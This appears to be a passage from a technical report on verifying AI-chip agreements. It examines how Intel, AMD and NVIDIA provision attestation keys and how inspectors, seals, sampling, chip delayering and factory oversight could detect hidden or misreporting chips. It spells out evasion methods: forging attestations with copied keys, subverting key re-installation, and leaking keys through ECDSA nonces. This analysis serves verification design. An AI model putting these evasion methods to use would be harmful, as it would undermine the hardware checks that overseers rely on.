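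In the first method, a machine at the manufacturer picks a random secret and writes it into the chip's fuses, tiny links that an electric current can permanently alter. The secret exists outside the chip at least briefly, and the manufacturer decides whether to keep a copy. Intel used to offer this as a service. Device makers who wanted to use EPID, Intel's older type of attestation, had to get keys from an issuer, and the only one available was Intel's own key generation facility.

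In the second method, the chip generates the secret itself, using a circuit that turns electrical noise into random numbers. It stores the secret in its fuses and sends out only the public key, which the provisioning authority certifies. If the chip works as described, no copy of the secret exists outside it. Bellemare mentions that Apple uses such a generator for the Secure Enclave, a security processor in its devices.

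With either method, the fused secret is often not the device key itself but the input from which the chip calculates it. If $s$ is the fused secret, $v$ the firmware version and $F$ a one-way function, the device key is

$$sk_v = F(s, v).$$

Each firmware version then has its own key. If a flaw in version 5 exposes $sk_5$ but not $s$, the chip can move to version 6 and sign with a key that the attacker doesn't know. But anyone who has $s$ can calculate the key for every version, so a copy of $s$ is more useful than a copy of any one device key.

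A chip can also get its secret from irregularities in its own silicon. Two transistors with the same design react slightly differently to the same voltage, and a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns such differences into a number unique to the chip. Bellemare prefers PUFs because the chip recalculates the number at every start instead of storing it in fuses, which a laboratory might be able to image. Heat and voltage disturb the measurement, so the chip has to correct errors to get the same key each time.

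PUFs are often called "manufacturer resistant" because the manufacturer can neither predict nor control the variations they rely on. It could still read the secret if it built the chip with a way to send it out. The designers of Sanctum, an academic processor with a PUF, assumed a manufacturer that might try to read the secret but would build the chip as designed. Bellemare wants protection from a manufacturer that also changes the design, and a state verifier would want the same.

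### Intel

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a program from the rest of the machine it runs on. SGX processors aren't AI chips, but AI servers need processors alongside their GPUs. Intel's engineers have published an account of SGX's keys. Intel's services for SGX also support TDX, a newer technology that protects whole virtual machines on Xeon server processors (Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands* covers both).

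Each SGX processor has two secrets fused into it. The provisioning root key supports attestation, and the root seal key protects data that programs store on the machine. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) states that Intel "stores a copy of the Provisioning Root Key". Intel uses the copy to calculate the processor's signing key and issues a certificate for that signing key. According to *SinClave* (2023), an academic paper on SGX, Intel generates the provisioning root key at its key generation facility. *Key Derivation*, an online guide and a weaker source, adds that the facility is offline and that Intel keeps the secrets in secure databases.

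Intel has ordinary reasons for keeping these secrets. The signing key changes with the firmware's security version, so after an update Intel has to certify a new key for every processor. With the stored secrets, it can calculate the new keys without contacting any of the machines. Intel also uses the secrets to check certificate requests, according to the online guide. Each request includes a value calculated from the processor's secret, and Intel repeats the calculation to confirm that the request came from a genuine processor. This protects Intel against outsiders who invent chips, but the stored secrets would also let Intel, or someone with access to its database, impersonate any real chip.

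None of this interferes with offline checking. Johnson and colleagues describe cloud providers that download the certificates in bulk and then need no contact with Intel while their servers run. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, written for users of a platform that computes on confidential data, recommends this form of attestation partly because it depends less on live services. It also states that users must trust Intel to store its copy of each root secret securely and use it only as documented.

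Intel treats the root seal key differently. It states that it generates the key at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems. If so, Intel's systems hold the key until Intel removes it. *SinClave* describes the processor as generating the key itself, which would be safer, but Intel's description is better evidence of what happens in its factory. An Intel support agent gave the same account on the company's forum.

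A manufacturer may still get a copy of a key created outside its factory. In an Intel server with several processors, the processors have to share one identity, so they generate new root secrets together when the server is assembled. Intel's infrastructure doesn't recognise these secrets, so the server has to register them. According to Intel, the server encrypts the shared secret and sends it to a registration service that Intel hosts. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes the secret to the service, which uses it to calculate and certify the server's signing keys.

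### AMD

AMD's server processors sign attestations with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The processor derives this key from "chip-unique secrets", according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation. The confidential-computing company enclaive says the processor uses hash functions to combine a secret fused into the chip with the firmware's version numbers, so that a chip with old firmware can't pass as one with newer firmware.

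AMD, unusually, generates each certificate when a customer requests it and doesn't store it, according to its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). The customer sends AMD's key service the chip's identity and a set of firmware version numbers. In an example on the IETF's wiki that fits this description, the reply arrived on 16 April 2025 at 10:27:23, and the certificate's validity began exactly 24 hours earlier, because AMD backdates each certificate by a day to allow for inaccurate clocks.

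The chip takes no part in this exchange and might be switched off. AMD even lets customers fetch certificates for firmware it hasn't released yet, so that they can upgrade without waiting. The specification's chapter on integration allows any version number in the permitted range, but its list of errors rejects numbers above the latest version. Under either rule, AMD can certify a key that the chip has never used.

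To do that, AMD needs the public half of the key. It could in theory have collected every possible public key at the factory. For the processors that AMD calls Milan and Genoa, three version numbers run from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, which gives

$$128^3 \times 256 = 536{,}870{,}912$$

combinations for each chip. At 49 bytes for a compressed public key, the table would take 26 gigabytes per chip. The newer Turin processors have a fifth number, which raises the total to 68.7 billion keys and 3.4 terabytes. No manufacturer would plausibly do this.

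It is much more likely that AMD has each chip's secret, or a value calculated from it, and repeats the chip's own calculation. A simple version of that calculation starts from a secret $s_{127}$ for the highest version number and hashes downwards:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i).$$

A chip that has $s_{20}$ can calculate the secrets for version 19 and below, but can't reverse the hash to reach version 21. This matches enclaive's understanding, given on another of its pages, that a chip can calculate its key for the current version or any earlier one. To certify the key for version 127, AMD would need $s_{127}$, from which it could calculate the secret key for every version.

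This is an inference, because the specification doesn't state that AMD keeps the secrets. Nor does the mathematics strictly require it. With elliptic-curve keys, a secret key $x$ has the public key $X = xG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on the curve. If the chip calculated later keys by adding a version-dependent number $t_v$ that AMD also knew, then

$$x_v = x + t_v, \qquad X_v = X + t_v G,$$

and AMD could calculate each new public key $X_v$ without ever learning $x$. The specification describes nothing of this kind. AMD does run the service on hardware security modules, which probably keep individual employees from reading the secrets, but AMD decides what the modules do.

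AMD also offers cloud providers a second kind of key, which a state verifier should refuse. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a signing key that is unique to a cloud provider and a firmware version but not to a chip. Its certificate names the provider, whereas a VCEK certificate names the chip, so one processor could sign reports that are presented as coming from a thousand. The key also comes from AMD's service, which keeps the seed used to derive it.

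### NVIDIA

In its description of the GB200 switch system, NVIDIA says that only the attesting devices hold their identity keys. The statement covers external roots of trust, internal roots of trust and TPMs, but not GPUs. It also doesn't specify how the keys were generated. A manufacturer could say the same if its factory generated the keys and then erased its copies, as Intel says it does with the root seal key. For the TPM, NVIDIA is also relying on the separate company that made the part.

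NVIDIA's white paper and the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues both describe a device key fused into the GPU. That description fits either method of creating the key, since a chip can write its own random number into fuses just as factory equipment can.

NVIDIA's certificate chains give it less reason to keep copies of device keys than Intel or AMD has. BlueField-3 generates the certificates below its device certificate each time it starts, much as H100 GPUs do, so a firmware update doesn't require a new certificate from NVIDIA. Once the factory has certified the device key, NVIDIA has no evident use for a copy in normal operation. That makes routine storage less likely, but NVIDIA could still keep copies under a secret order.

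| Secret | Where it originates | Does the manufacturer have a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel provisioning root key | Intel's key generation facility | Yes, according to Intel's engineers |
| Intel root seal key | On Intel's systems, by Intel's account | Intel says it erases the key |
| Intel shared secret for servers with several processors | In the assembled server | The server sends one to Intel's service |
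| AMD chip secret behind the VCEK | Not stated in AMD's specification | Very probably, or a value derived from it |
| AMD seed behind the VLEK | AMD's key service | Yes |
| NVIDIA switch-tray identity keys | Not stated with NVIDIA's claim | NVIDIA says only the devices know them |

### What a copy allows

In the signature scheme that NVIDIA lists for its switch trays, a secret key takes up 48 bytes. If H100 device keys were the same size, a prover with copies of the keys for all 10,000 declared H100s could store them in 480 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up.

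A server with copies of device keys answers a verifier's nonce the same way as a server with extra device keys, except that every certificate down to the device key is the genuine chip's own. The start-up certificate is new, but genuine chips make new ones too, and nobody would expect to find those in a public log.

The prover can now move 500 of the chips to a secret site. A careful count at the factory might reveal invented chips, because their certificates would have no hardware behind them, but copied keys leave every count correct. NVIDIA made 10,000 chips, sold them to this buyer and issued one certificate for each, and the prover has declared all of them.

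It could also leave the chips where they are. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 run firmware without the agreed limits, while the server uses copies of their keys to sign measurements of the permitted version. Inspectors who counted the chips in the building would find all 10,000, as declared, but the firmware check would not detect the altered firmware. If the agreement relied on signed records of each chip's work, the server could forge those too.

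Stored copies of device secrets can be misused even if nobody planned it when the chips were made. A company could store the secrets in 2024 for harmless reasons, and a government could demand them in 2027, once it knew which chips an agreement covered. Handing them over would leave no entry in a public log, whereas certifying an extra device key in 2027 would leave a dated one.

The damage from a theft would also be hard to repair. A thief with a database of root secrets could impersonate every processor in it, and firmware updates wouldn't help, because the thief could calculate the new keys just as the manufacturer does. Revoking the certificates would stop the thief, but the genuine chips would then fail verification too. Secrecy also depends on owners being unable to extract device keys from their chips.

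If the chipmaker answers to the verifier's government, that government can use the copies to make a false accusation. The United States could take the device key of an H100 that China had declared, use it to sign an attestation listing forbidden firmware, and show the attestation to the other parties. If the United States used a second certificate for the same chip instead, China could expose the conflict by producing the chip, but a copied key creates no conflict. Having the chip answer a challenge in front of neutral observers would only confirm that the key on the incriminating attestation belongs to that chip. China could show that the chip runs permitted firmware today, but not what it ran last month.

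An agreement could protect an honest prover from a fabricated charge by requiring a countersignature. China would use a key it had made itself to sign every answer it passed on, and an attestation without that signature wouldn't count as evidence. This would also exclude a genuine attestation that a whistleblower had smuggled out of a data centre, so the verifier might not accept the rule.

Numbering signatures in sequence would help in some cases. If the firmware did this, a chip and its copy would eventually use the same number for different messages, and the two signatures together would show that something was wrong. A cheating prover could avoid detection by never letting the real chip answer. An innocent prover could use the method to show that someone else was signing with its chip's key, but not who.

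### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Someone who holds a copy of a device key can prove that the copy exists by signing a fresh nonce while the chip is switched off. There is no similar way to prove that no copy exists, because copying a key doesn't change the original and leaves no trace in the chip or its attestations.

Customers can't validate how the root seal key stays private from Intel. Intel states in its article on the key that it removes all traces of it, which may well be true, but customers can't validate that either. An auditor who watched Intel erase one machine would still have to establish that no backup or second machine had received the key. Even an honest manufacturer therefore can't demonstrate that it kept no copy.

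Creating the key inside the chip makes the manufacturer's records less important, but the verifier then has to trust the circuit that creates it. Suppose the random-number generator is a fake, and the chip calculates its secret from its serial number $id$ and a master secret $m$ that the chipmaker has hidden in the design:

$$sk = F(m, id).$$

These keys look random to anyone without $m$, and statistical tests on millions of public keys would find nothing. The chipmaker wouldn't need a database, because it could recalculate any key from $m$ and the serial number. The same method would work behind a circuit presented as a PUF. It is risky for the chipmaker because $m$ would have to be in every chip, and a laboratory that extracted it from one could calculate the keys of all the others. Detecting this method would require examining the hardware or the code that ran during provisioning.

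### Keys installed after manufacture

If the manufacturer may have copied a device's private key, the owner or the verifier could replace that key after delivery. Replacing only the certificate chain would not be enough, because anyone with a copy of the key could still produce valid signatures, even though they would now lead up to the verifier's root instead of the manufacturer's. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, but NVIDIA's documentation mentions only chains, not new keys.

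The Open Compute Project's draft on provisioning, to which engineers from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom contributed, discusses a design that does this. In Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, the factory gives the chip a secret $s$. When the owner receives the chip, it can program further random bits $e$ into separate fuses. The chip then calculates a second identity key from both:

$$sk_{\text{new}} = F(s, e).$$

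A thief who copied $s$ in the factory doesn't know $e$ and can't calculate the new key. The draft presents this as protection against attackers in the supply chain.

Before certifying the new public key, the verifier needs evidence that the matching private key is inside the chip. An ordinary certificate request can't show this, since a laptop could send one too. The draft therefore has the device sign the request with a key that already has a certificate. The request can include the verifier's nonce and a list of what went into the new key, such as the owner's random bits. On a new device, the signing key's certificate comes from the manufacturer.

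So the old key vouches for the new one, and a copy of the old key defeats the procedure:

1. The prover's server generates an ordinary key pair.
2. It writes a request for a certificate and claims that the key comes from the chip's fuses.
3. It signs the request, including the verifier's nonce, with the copy of the old key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's chain and certifies a key that was never in a chip.

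From then on, the server can answer under the verifier's own root. Because the verifier has put considerable work into the process, it may trust the result more than it trusted the original certificate.

The new key helps if the installation was honest. The Open Compute Project describes the remaining trust in the vendor as "point-in-time", meaning that it ends when the owner's certificate is issued. If the verifier installs keys in 2027, someone who steals the factory secrets in 2028 can't use them to impersonate those chips, and neither can a government that orders NVIDIA to hand them over that year. The new key doesn't protect against a prover that already has copies of the secrets on the day of installation. The draft allows operators to use other evidence of authenticity on that day, and the obvious option for a state verifier is to have an inspector connect to the chip by cable.

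If either the prover or the verifier chooses $e$ alone, that side can calculate the new key once the chipmaker supplies $s$, and a verifier could use the key to fabricate evidence. An agreement could instead have each side contribute random bits, $e_P$ from the prover and $e_V$ from the verifier, so that the key becomes $F(s, e_P, e_V)$. Neither side could then calculate it with only the chipmaker's help. The inspector would have to enter $e_V$ directly, without the prover seeing it. Sending it encrypted over the network wouldn't be safe, because the encryption would depend on a key already in the chip, which the chipmaker might have copied.

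Intel's system for servers with several processors lets the owner choose who receives the secret. Johnson and colleagues explain that a server can have only one registration service at a time, but its owner can delete the shared keys, generate new ones and register with another service. In principle, a neutral body could run that service and receive the new secrets instead of Intel, but it would still need Intel's certificates to recognise genuine processors.

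All these schemes require the chip to use the new random bits as described. A rigged chip could use only 20 of them. Its public key would still change whenever the verifier entered new bits, so the chip would pass a simple test. But each chip would have only $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible keys, and a chipmaker that knew $s$ could try them until one matched the public key on the verifier's certificate.

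## What physical inspection can establish

Inspectors at a data centre can test several of the premises behind the certificate chain. They can challenge a chip by cable to test whether a declared identity belongs to a real chip. They can use counts and seals to test whether the prover has declared every chip at the sites they may enter. They can also take some chips apart and examine the silicon to test whether the hardware could misreport. No inspection can confirm the remaining premise, that only the chip holds its device key.

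### Challenging a chip in person

Suppose again that a prover declares 10,000 H100s and that 500 of the identities are extra device keys on a server. Over the network, all 10,000 pass. An inspector on site could proceed like this:

1. Before the visit, the prover hands over a list with the building, rack and slot of every declared identity.
2. The inspector draws an identity at random from the list and walks to its slot. From then on, nobody else touches the server.
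3. The inspector takes out the GPU and installs it in a computer that the verifier has brought, with no network connection and inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
4. The inspector sends a fresh nonce and checks the answer against the stored root key. The certificate has to name the identity from step 2.

The list prevents the prover from waiting for the draw and then showing the inspector a spare chip. A prover who lists 10,000 slots but owns only 9,500 chips has to leave 500 slots empty or fill them with dummies.

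To find identities that have no physical chip, the inspector has to pick identities from the list and look for the matching chips. Picking chips at random from the racks would not reveal these identities, because it only turns up chips that exist.

Step 3 is laborious because many H100s are mounted eight to a board, so the inspector would have to move the whole board. But the step matters because a GPU communicates through the computer that houses it. The prover's computer could hold an extra device key and sign the nonce itself while a dummy sat in the slot. The inspector can also ask for a calculation that only an AI chip could finish in time, which a dummy would fail.

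A chipmaker that helps the prover could get around this by signing firmware that lets a genuine H100 answer with an extra device key, so that one chip passes under two identities. Someone would still have to put that chip in the right slot before the draw, and it can't be in two slots at once, so the inspector could catch the trick by also counting the chips.

In-person challenges expose some uses of a copied key. If the prover has moved 500 chips to a secret site and a server answers for them with copies of their keys, their slots are empty or contain dummies, and the inspector will discover this the first time one of their identities is drawn. If a chip whose key was copied is still in its slot, it passes the check, because copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. While the chip is unplugged, the inspector could send a second challenge for the same identity over the usual network. An answer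 would prove that a copy exists, but a careful prover would switch off that server before the inspector arrived.

The check also provides little evidence about which firmware the GPU was running before the move. Moving the GPU cuts its power, so the attestation afterwards covers only the firmware it loaded in the inspector's computer. The inspector could challenge the chip in its rack before anyone can restart it, but the nonce would then pass through the prover's server, where a copy of the chip's key could be used to sign in its place.

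### How many chips to check

Let $N$ be the number of declared identities, $F$ the number of false ones, and $n$ the number that the inspector checks, never drawing the same identity twice. The probability of finding at least one false identity is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-F}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{F}{N}\right)^n.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only genuine identities. The approximation on the right works when the inspector checks a small part of the total. For $N = 10{,}000$, the exact formula gives these numbers:

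| False identities | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

A few dozen checks are enough to expose fraud on a scale that would change the verifier's estimate of computing power. If each check takes half an hour, one team working eight hours a day needs four days for 59 checks and about 162 days for 2,588. The 162-day search is probably not worth doing, since ten false identities add only 0.1% to the declared total.

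The formula assumes that the inspector chooses at random and that the prover can neither predict nor influence the choice. If the prover knew which rows the inspector would visit, it could keep the genuine chips in those rows, and 294 checks would find nothing wrong. The prover may also suspect the inspector of choosing racks for their intelligence value. To address both concerns, each side could choose a secret number, and they could reveal the numbers at the same time and use the sum to make the random selection.

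The formula also assumes that the test never misses a false identity. If the test missed them half the time, at random, the inspector would need about 590 checks instead of 294. But if it always misses a certain kind of fake, even checking all 10,000 identities won't find any fakes of that kind.

### Counts and seals

A count covers every AI chip in the building, including any that aren't on the list. It can reveal a shortage, such as 9,500 chips where the prover declared 10,000, or a surplus that the prover kept for undeclared work. The inspector can't rely on labels for the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers don't withstand an adversary, and the workers in the Super Micro case needed only hair dryers to move the labels. But an inspector who counts all the objects and challenges a random sample of them can estimate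 how many are dummies.

Chips can also be moved between inspections. If inspectors count a site in Virginia on Monday and one in Ohio on Wednesday, a truck could carry 500 chips from Virginia to Ohio on Tuesday, and both counts would include them. The inspectors have to count all the sites at once or make sure that no chips leave a site after the count.

Seals serve the latter purpose. A seal is a tag or wire that nobody can open and close again without leaving visible damage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites as a precedent the IAEA, which has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance. With eight GPUs and one seal per server, 10,000 chips would need 1,250 seals, and four million would need 500,000, more than 20 times as many as the IAEA has in place.

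Once an inspector has challenged a chip in person and sealed its server, the next inspector can identify the server by its seal instead of repeating the challenge. That check needs no certificate and doesn't involve the chipmaker. It works only while the server stays shut, but GPUs fail often enough that technicians will want to open servers regularly. Someone from the verifier's side, or a camera, would have to watch each repair.

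Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras that show the hardware without revealing what it computes. They also want their proposed devices to log when the power goes on and off, so that the owner has to explain any gap. For an ordinary H100, the chipmaker's own firmware would have to keep such a log, so a verifier who distrusts the chipmaker would prefer the camera. Baker and colleagues take another practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors check a facility's design while it is under construction. In a data centre, this could rule out a hidden room containing a second cluster.

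Physical inspection can't find chips at sites that the inspectors don't know about. Every seal in Virginia can be intact while 2,000 undeclared H100s run in a warehouse elsewhere. Seals do stop the prover from taking chips out of declared data centres to use in hidden ones, so it would have to get them from new production, smugglers, or stock that it bought before the agreement and never declared.

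### Taking chips apart

An in-person challenge shows that the response came from a real chip, but a real chip can still misreport if its designer or manufacturer built it to do so. To test for that, Baker and colleagues propose "delayering" a random sample of chips. A laboratory removes each chip's layers one at a time and photographs every layer with a scanning electron microscope. Chip companies already do this to diagnose failures and gather evidence in patent disputes.

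The laboratory then has to check that the photographed layout matches the one the chipmaker claims to have used, and that the claimed layout contains the claimed circuit and nothing more. If the verifier distrusts the designer as well as the factory, it also has to study the claimed circuit for backdoors, which requires the chipmaker to disclose the design. Baker and colleagues add that the laboratory may need to image the memory that holds the chip's earliest firmware, because firmware that verifies itself can hide its own faults.

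The best public test of such imaging used much simpler chips. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations, the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre nodes. The researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back to expose the lowest layer, which holds the logic cells, small standard circuits that each perform one operation. The four chips had 3.4 million cells in total. One group had made ten changes per chip, and the other searched for them by comparing the images with the design files.

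Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers changed the design files after manufacture, so that the unaltered chips no longer matched them. Those looking for the changes found all 30 for the three older chips and seven of the ten for the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt caused some of the false alarms, since a single speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres.

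Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, using a method that missed none of the original changes. But they also found, worryingly, that every chip's cell library (the set of standard cells its designers could choose from) contained cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in the images. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and they expect it to grow as features shrink. H100s are made with a far more advanced process than any of the four chips. Better microscopes alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the cells themselves are so alike.

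Dorschel and colleagues also suggest that designers avoid the confusable cells. Doing so made the circuit in their 28-nanometre example only 0.013% larger. This would help with future chips. But both studies assume an honest designer and a suspect factory, whereas here the designer is under suspicion too. An agreement would have to require designs without such cells and let the verifier's experts check that the cells are absent.

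#### Time and cost

The microscope needed about 36 hours for 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip, and the analysis took about four more. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one layer of one H100 would take

$$\frac{814}{0.962} \times 36 \approx 30{,}500 \text{ hours},$$

or about three and a half years on one microscope. Forty-two microscopes could finish in a month. The real figure would be higher, since the H100's features are smaller and need more detailed images, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

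Baker and colleagues describe expensive ways to speed up this inspection. A laboratory could strip each of several chips down to a different layer and photograph all the layers at the same time. It could also examine several samples in parallel, or use machines with many electron beams. They note that some machines that draw patterns for chip production already have 260,000 beams.

The laboratory could also limit the search to the circuits that hold the device key and sign attestations. If those circuits covered one square millimetre, each layer would take less than two days. But Baker and colleagues report that NVIDIA's GPUs have no region reserved for security, and Gu and colleagues couldn't tell which of the H100's processors produces the attestation report. Before the laboratory could narrow its search, NVIDIA would have to say where to look, and the verifier would have to confirm that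 nothing elsewhere on the chip could interfere.

X-rays can image a chip's interior without destroying the chip, but the process is slow. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso) reports a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 4 nanometres, sharp enough to show modern transistors. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though this could in theory fall to one. The sharpest methods of this kind need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

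Laboratory equipment is more accessible but can't yet inspect a whole H100. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector (2026)*, researchers imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of an old 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours and estimated that two hours would have been enough. Even if an inspector needed only the lowest micrometre of an H100, they would have to image nearly 700,000 regions of that size, which would take about 155 years at two hours each.

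Infrared inspection is much cheaper. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon (2023)* describes how a lightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuitry through the back of the chip while it is still in its product. The aim is to rule out extra circuitry. The light has a wavelength of around a micrometre, so the camera can show large blocks of a circuit but not individual transistors. An inspector might use it to check that all the chips in a data centre have the same general layout as the few that a laboratory has taken apart.

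#### What a destroyed sample says about the rest

The laboratory can't return the chips it has examined, and its findings apply to the others only statistically. The sampling formula is the same as for identities. If 1% of 10,000 chips are rigged, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 294 chips, which would cost $8.8 million at $30,000 each, not counting microscope time.

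Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one in every 1,000 finished devices. At that rate, the chance of testing at least one rigged device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them and under 10% if there are 100. These figures again assume that the examination would detect a rigged chip, and the lookalike cells show that it may not.

Examining even a handful of H100s has some value. A backdoor in every chip is easier to find, because any sample will contain it. Building it into only some of the chips takes more work and would be harder to keep secret. Factories print circuits from master patterns called masks, and a specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that a change to a mask would normally leave a paper trail and be known to many people in the company.

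A laboratory examining the silicon could also see that the random-number generator is real and that no circuit sends the secret key out. But if factory equipment wrote the key into the fuses, the laboratory could not determine whether the equipment kept a copy, because the chip would look the same either way.

### Inspection by the chipmaker

NVIDIA already checks some shipments in person at customers' sites. These checks are useful for American export controls, because the government wants to know whether the customer still has the chips and has little reason to suspect NVIDIA of helping to hide them. A Chinese verifier would have no more reason to trust a count by NVIDIA's staff than to trust NVIDIA's certificates, because a chipmaker willing to issue 500 extra device keys would also be willing to report 500 extra chips.

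Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body or several states, rather than the manufacturer, to test devices. They would assign chips to testing facilities at random, so that a manufacturer couldn't steer a bad batch to a friendly facility. They also suggest that each major bloc keep a representative in the facilities involved in production.

Independent inspectors still need the chipmaker's design files to compare with the images. The chipmaker should hand over fingerprints of those files before the draw, so that it can't wait to see which chips the laboratory has chosen and then supply files that match them. The inspectors would also have to take the chips from the rack to the laboratory themselves, since a chipmaker or prover that handled the transport could swap them on the way.

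The prover and the chipmaker have reasons to resist inspection. An inspector in a data centre may learn things unrelated to the agreement, so Baker and colleagues recommend that the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, as is the practice in nuclear arms control. Laboratory examination is a harder problem, because a full set of images of an H100 would be valuable to a Chinese chip designer. A jointly run laboratory could examine the chips and release only a verdict, but the two governments would have to agree on staff and equipment that both trust.

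### Monitoring devices outside the chip

The verifier could watch the chip from outside with devices that have their own keys, instead of inspecting the chip's own security features. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device. A network tap records samples of the data that pass between servers or chips. An analog sensor measures physical quantities such as power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Neither needs a certificate from NVIDIA, and a prover with copies of every H100 device key could not use those keys to forge a tap's records.

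The simplest physical check compares the declared number of chips with measured electricity use. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, while 9,500 draw 6.65. A meter for the whole building would register the missing 350 kilowatts, but the prover could hide the gap by running electric heaters. Sensors on individual servers are harder to fool, because a working GPU's power use rises and falls with its calculations.

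To find out what the chips compute, the verifier could use taps to record data and rerun a random part of the declared work on computers it trusts. If the results differ from the recorded data, the declaration was false. Sensors could also reveal work that runs more slowly or uses more power than it should, which would suggest that the chips are also doing something else.

These methods need a lot of development. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that recorded everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Connections between individual chips are faster still, and NVIDIA's are proprietary, so tapping them would mean redesigning the hardware. If the traffic is encrypted, the prover has to share the keys. The estimates also have wide margins of error, and Baker and colleagues consider external devices best suited to agreements that can tolerate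 a small share of undeclared computing. Narrower margins might require a device for every chip, or millions of devices.

Rerunning the work can also bring back some of the dependence on the chipmaker. The easiest way to rerun work from an H100 is on another H100, and if NVIDIA rigged one, it could have rigged both. To avoid this, the verifier could have the prover convert its code for another manufacturer's chips. The verifier could also imitate the H100 in software, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation as the original work.

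The external devices need inspection too. The prover will suspect that a tap is being used to steal its models, and the verifier will suspect the prover of opening the tap and altering it. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides examine, joint oversight of production, and tamper-evident enclosures. Inspectors would regularly check a random sample of the enclosures, and the prover could scan the devices and take some apart. Inspecting taps and sensors therefore involves the same sampling problem as inspecting GPUs. The devices can also monitor only the sites where they are installed.

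The monitoring devices should be much easier to examine than an H100. A power sensor doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing process, so its chip could be small and have large features. Puschner and colleagues found every change on their 90-nanometre chip after about 34 hours at the microscope. If the designer also avoided the lookalike cells, a laboratory could check the sensor chip in a few days, whereas the GPU would take years.

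## What oversight of key provisioning can establish

An inspector in a data centre examines a chip months or years after it received its device key. Nothing on the chip shows whether the factory kept a copy of the key, or how many other certificates the same provisioning authority signed that day. An observer on the production line could have learned a good deal about both.

Suppose an agreement lets a joint American and Chinese team watch every place where a chipmaker provisions AI chips. The observers can't see a key, but they can control the test station that holds the chip, the signing module, and the cable that connects the two. The signing module is the hardware security module that contains the provisioning authority's secret key.

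### From the test socket to the shipping box

The order of the steps varies between factories. For example, workers on one line might package a die, put the packaged chip in a socket at the test station, and give it a key there.

The station sends a command, and the chip creates its device key. The observers want to know that the secret came from the chip's own random-number generator, not the station. They can agree on the station's software in advance, compare its fingerprint at the start of each shift, and record everything sent over the cable. If the chip receives only short, fixed commands, the station can't have supplied the secret.

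What comes out is harder to judge. The chip should release only its public key, but a normal certificate request also contains a signature made with the new secret key, and a signature has room for a leak. In ECDSA, the scheme that NVIDIA lists for its switch trays, the chip picks a fresh secret number $k$ for each signature and releases two numbers, $r$ and $s$. The first depends only on $k$. With $d$ for the device key, $z$ for the fingerprint of the message and $q$ for a fixed public number, the second is

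$$s = k^{-1}(z + r d) \bmod q.$$

Anyone who can predict $k$ can rearrange this to get the device key:

$$d = r^{-1}(s k - z) \bmod q.$$

A rigged chip could choose $k$ by a formula known to the chipmaker, who could then work out the device key from the chip's first signature. The traffic on the cable would look normal. The Open Compute Project's draft allows a request with zeros in place of this signature, for devices that can't sign with certain keys. That would prevent the leak at the factory, but the chip could still leak the same key in its first attestation. To rule this out, someone has to examine the signing circuit and its code.

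Next the station sends the public key and the chip's serial number to the signing module. The module should sign once for each chip that has passed its tests, and for nothing else. It can't distinguish a chip's request from a laptop's, so the observers have to seal the stations and make sure the module accepts requests only from those stations. Otherwise someone could use the module to issue fraudulent certificates, as the intruder at DigiNotar did. The observers can also pick finished chips at random and challenge them by cable.

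The module should also keep a counter that goes up by one with every signature and that nobody can reset. At the start and end of each shift, the observers send the module a nonce, and it signs and returns the nonce and the counter's value. Meanwhile, other observers count the packaged chips.

When chips fail a later test, workers can crush them in front of the observers, or record their serial numbers and store them under seal. Without this step, a chipmaker could write off a working chip as faulty and send it to an undeclared data centre.

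| Check | Power it restrains | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip creates its own key | Keeping key copies | A random-number generator that the chipmaker can predict |
| Only the public key leaves | Keeping key copies | A leak hidden in the chip's signatures |
| One certificate per tested chip | Issuing extra device keys | The same signing key in a second module elsewhere |
| The counter matches the number of chips | Issuing extra device keys | Signatures saved on chips that failed before certification |
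| Rejects destroyed or recorded | Supplying undeclared chips | Dies removed before packaging |

### 42,350 signatures for 42,000 chips

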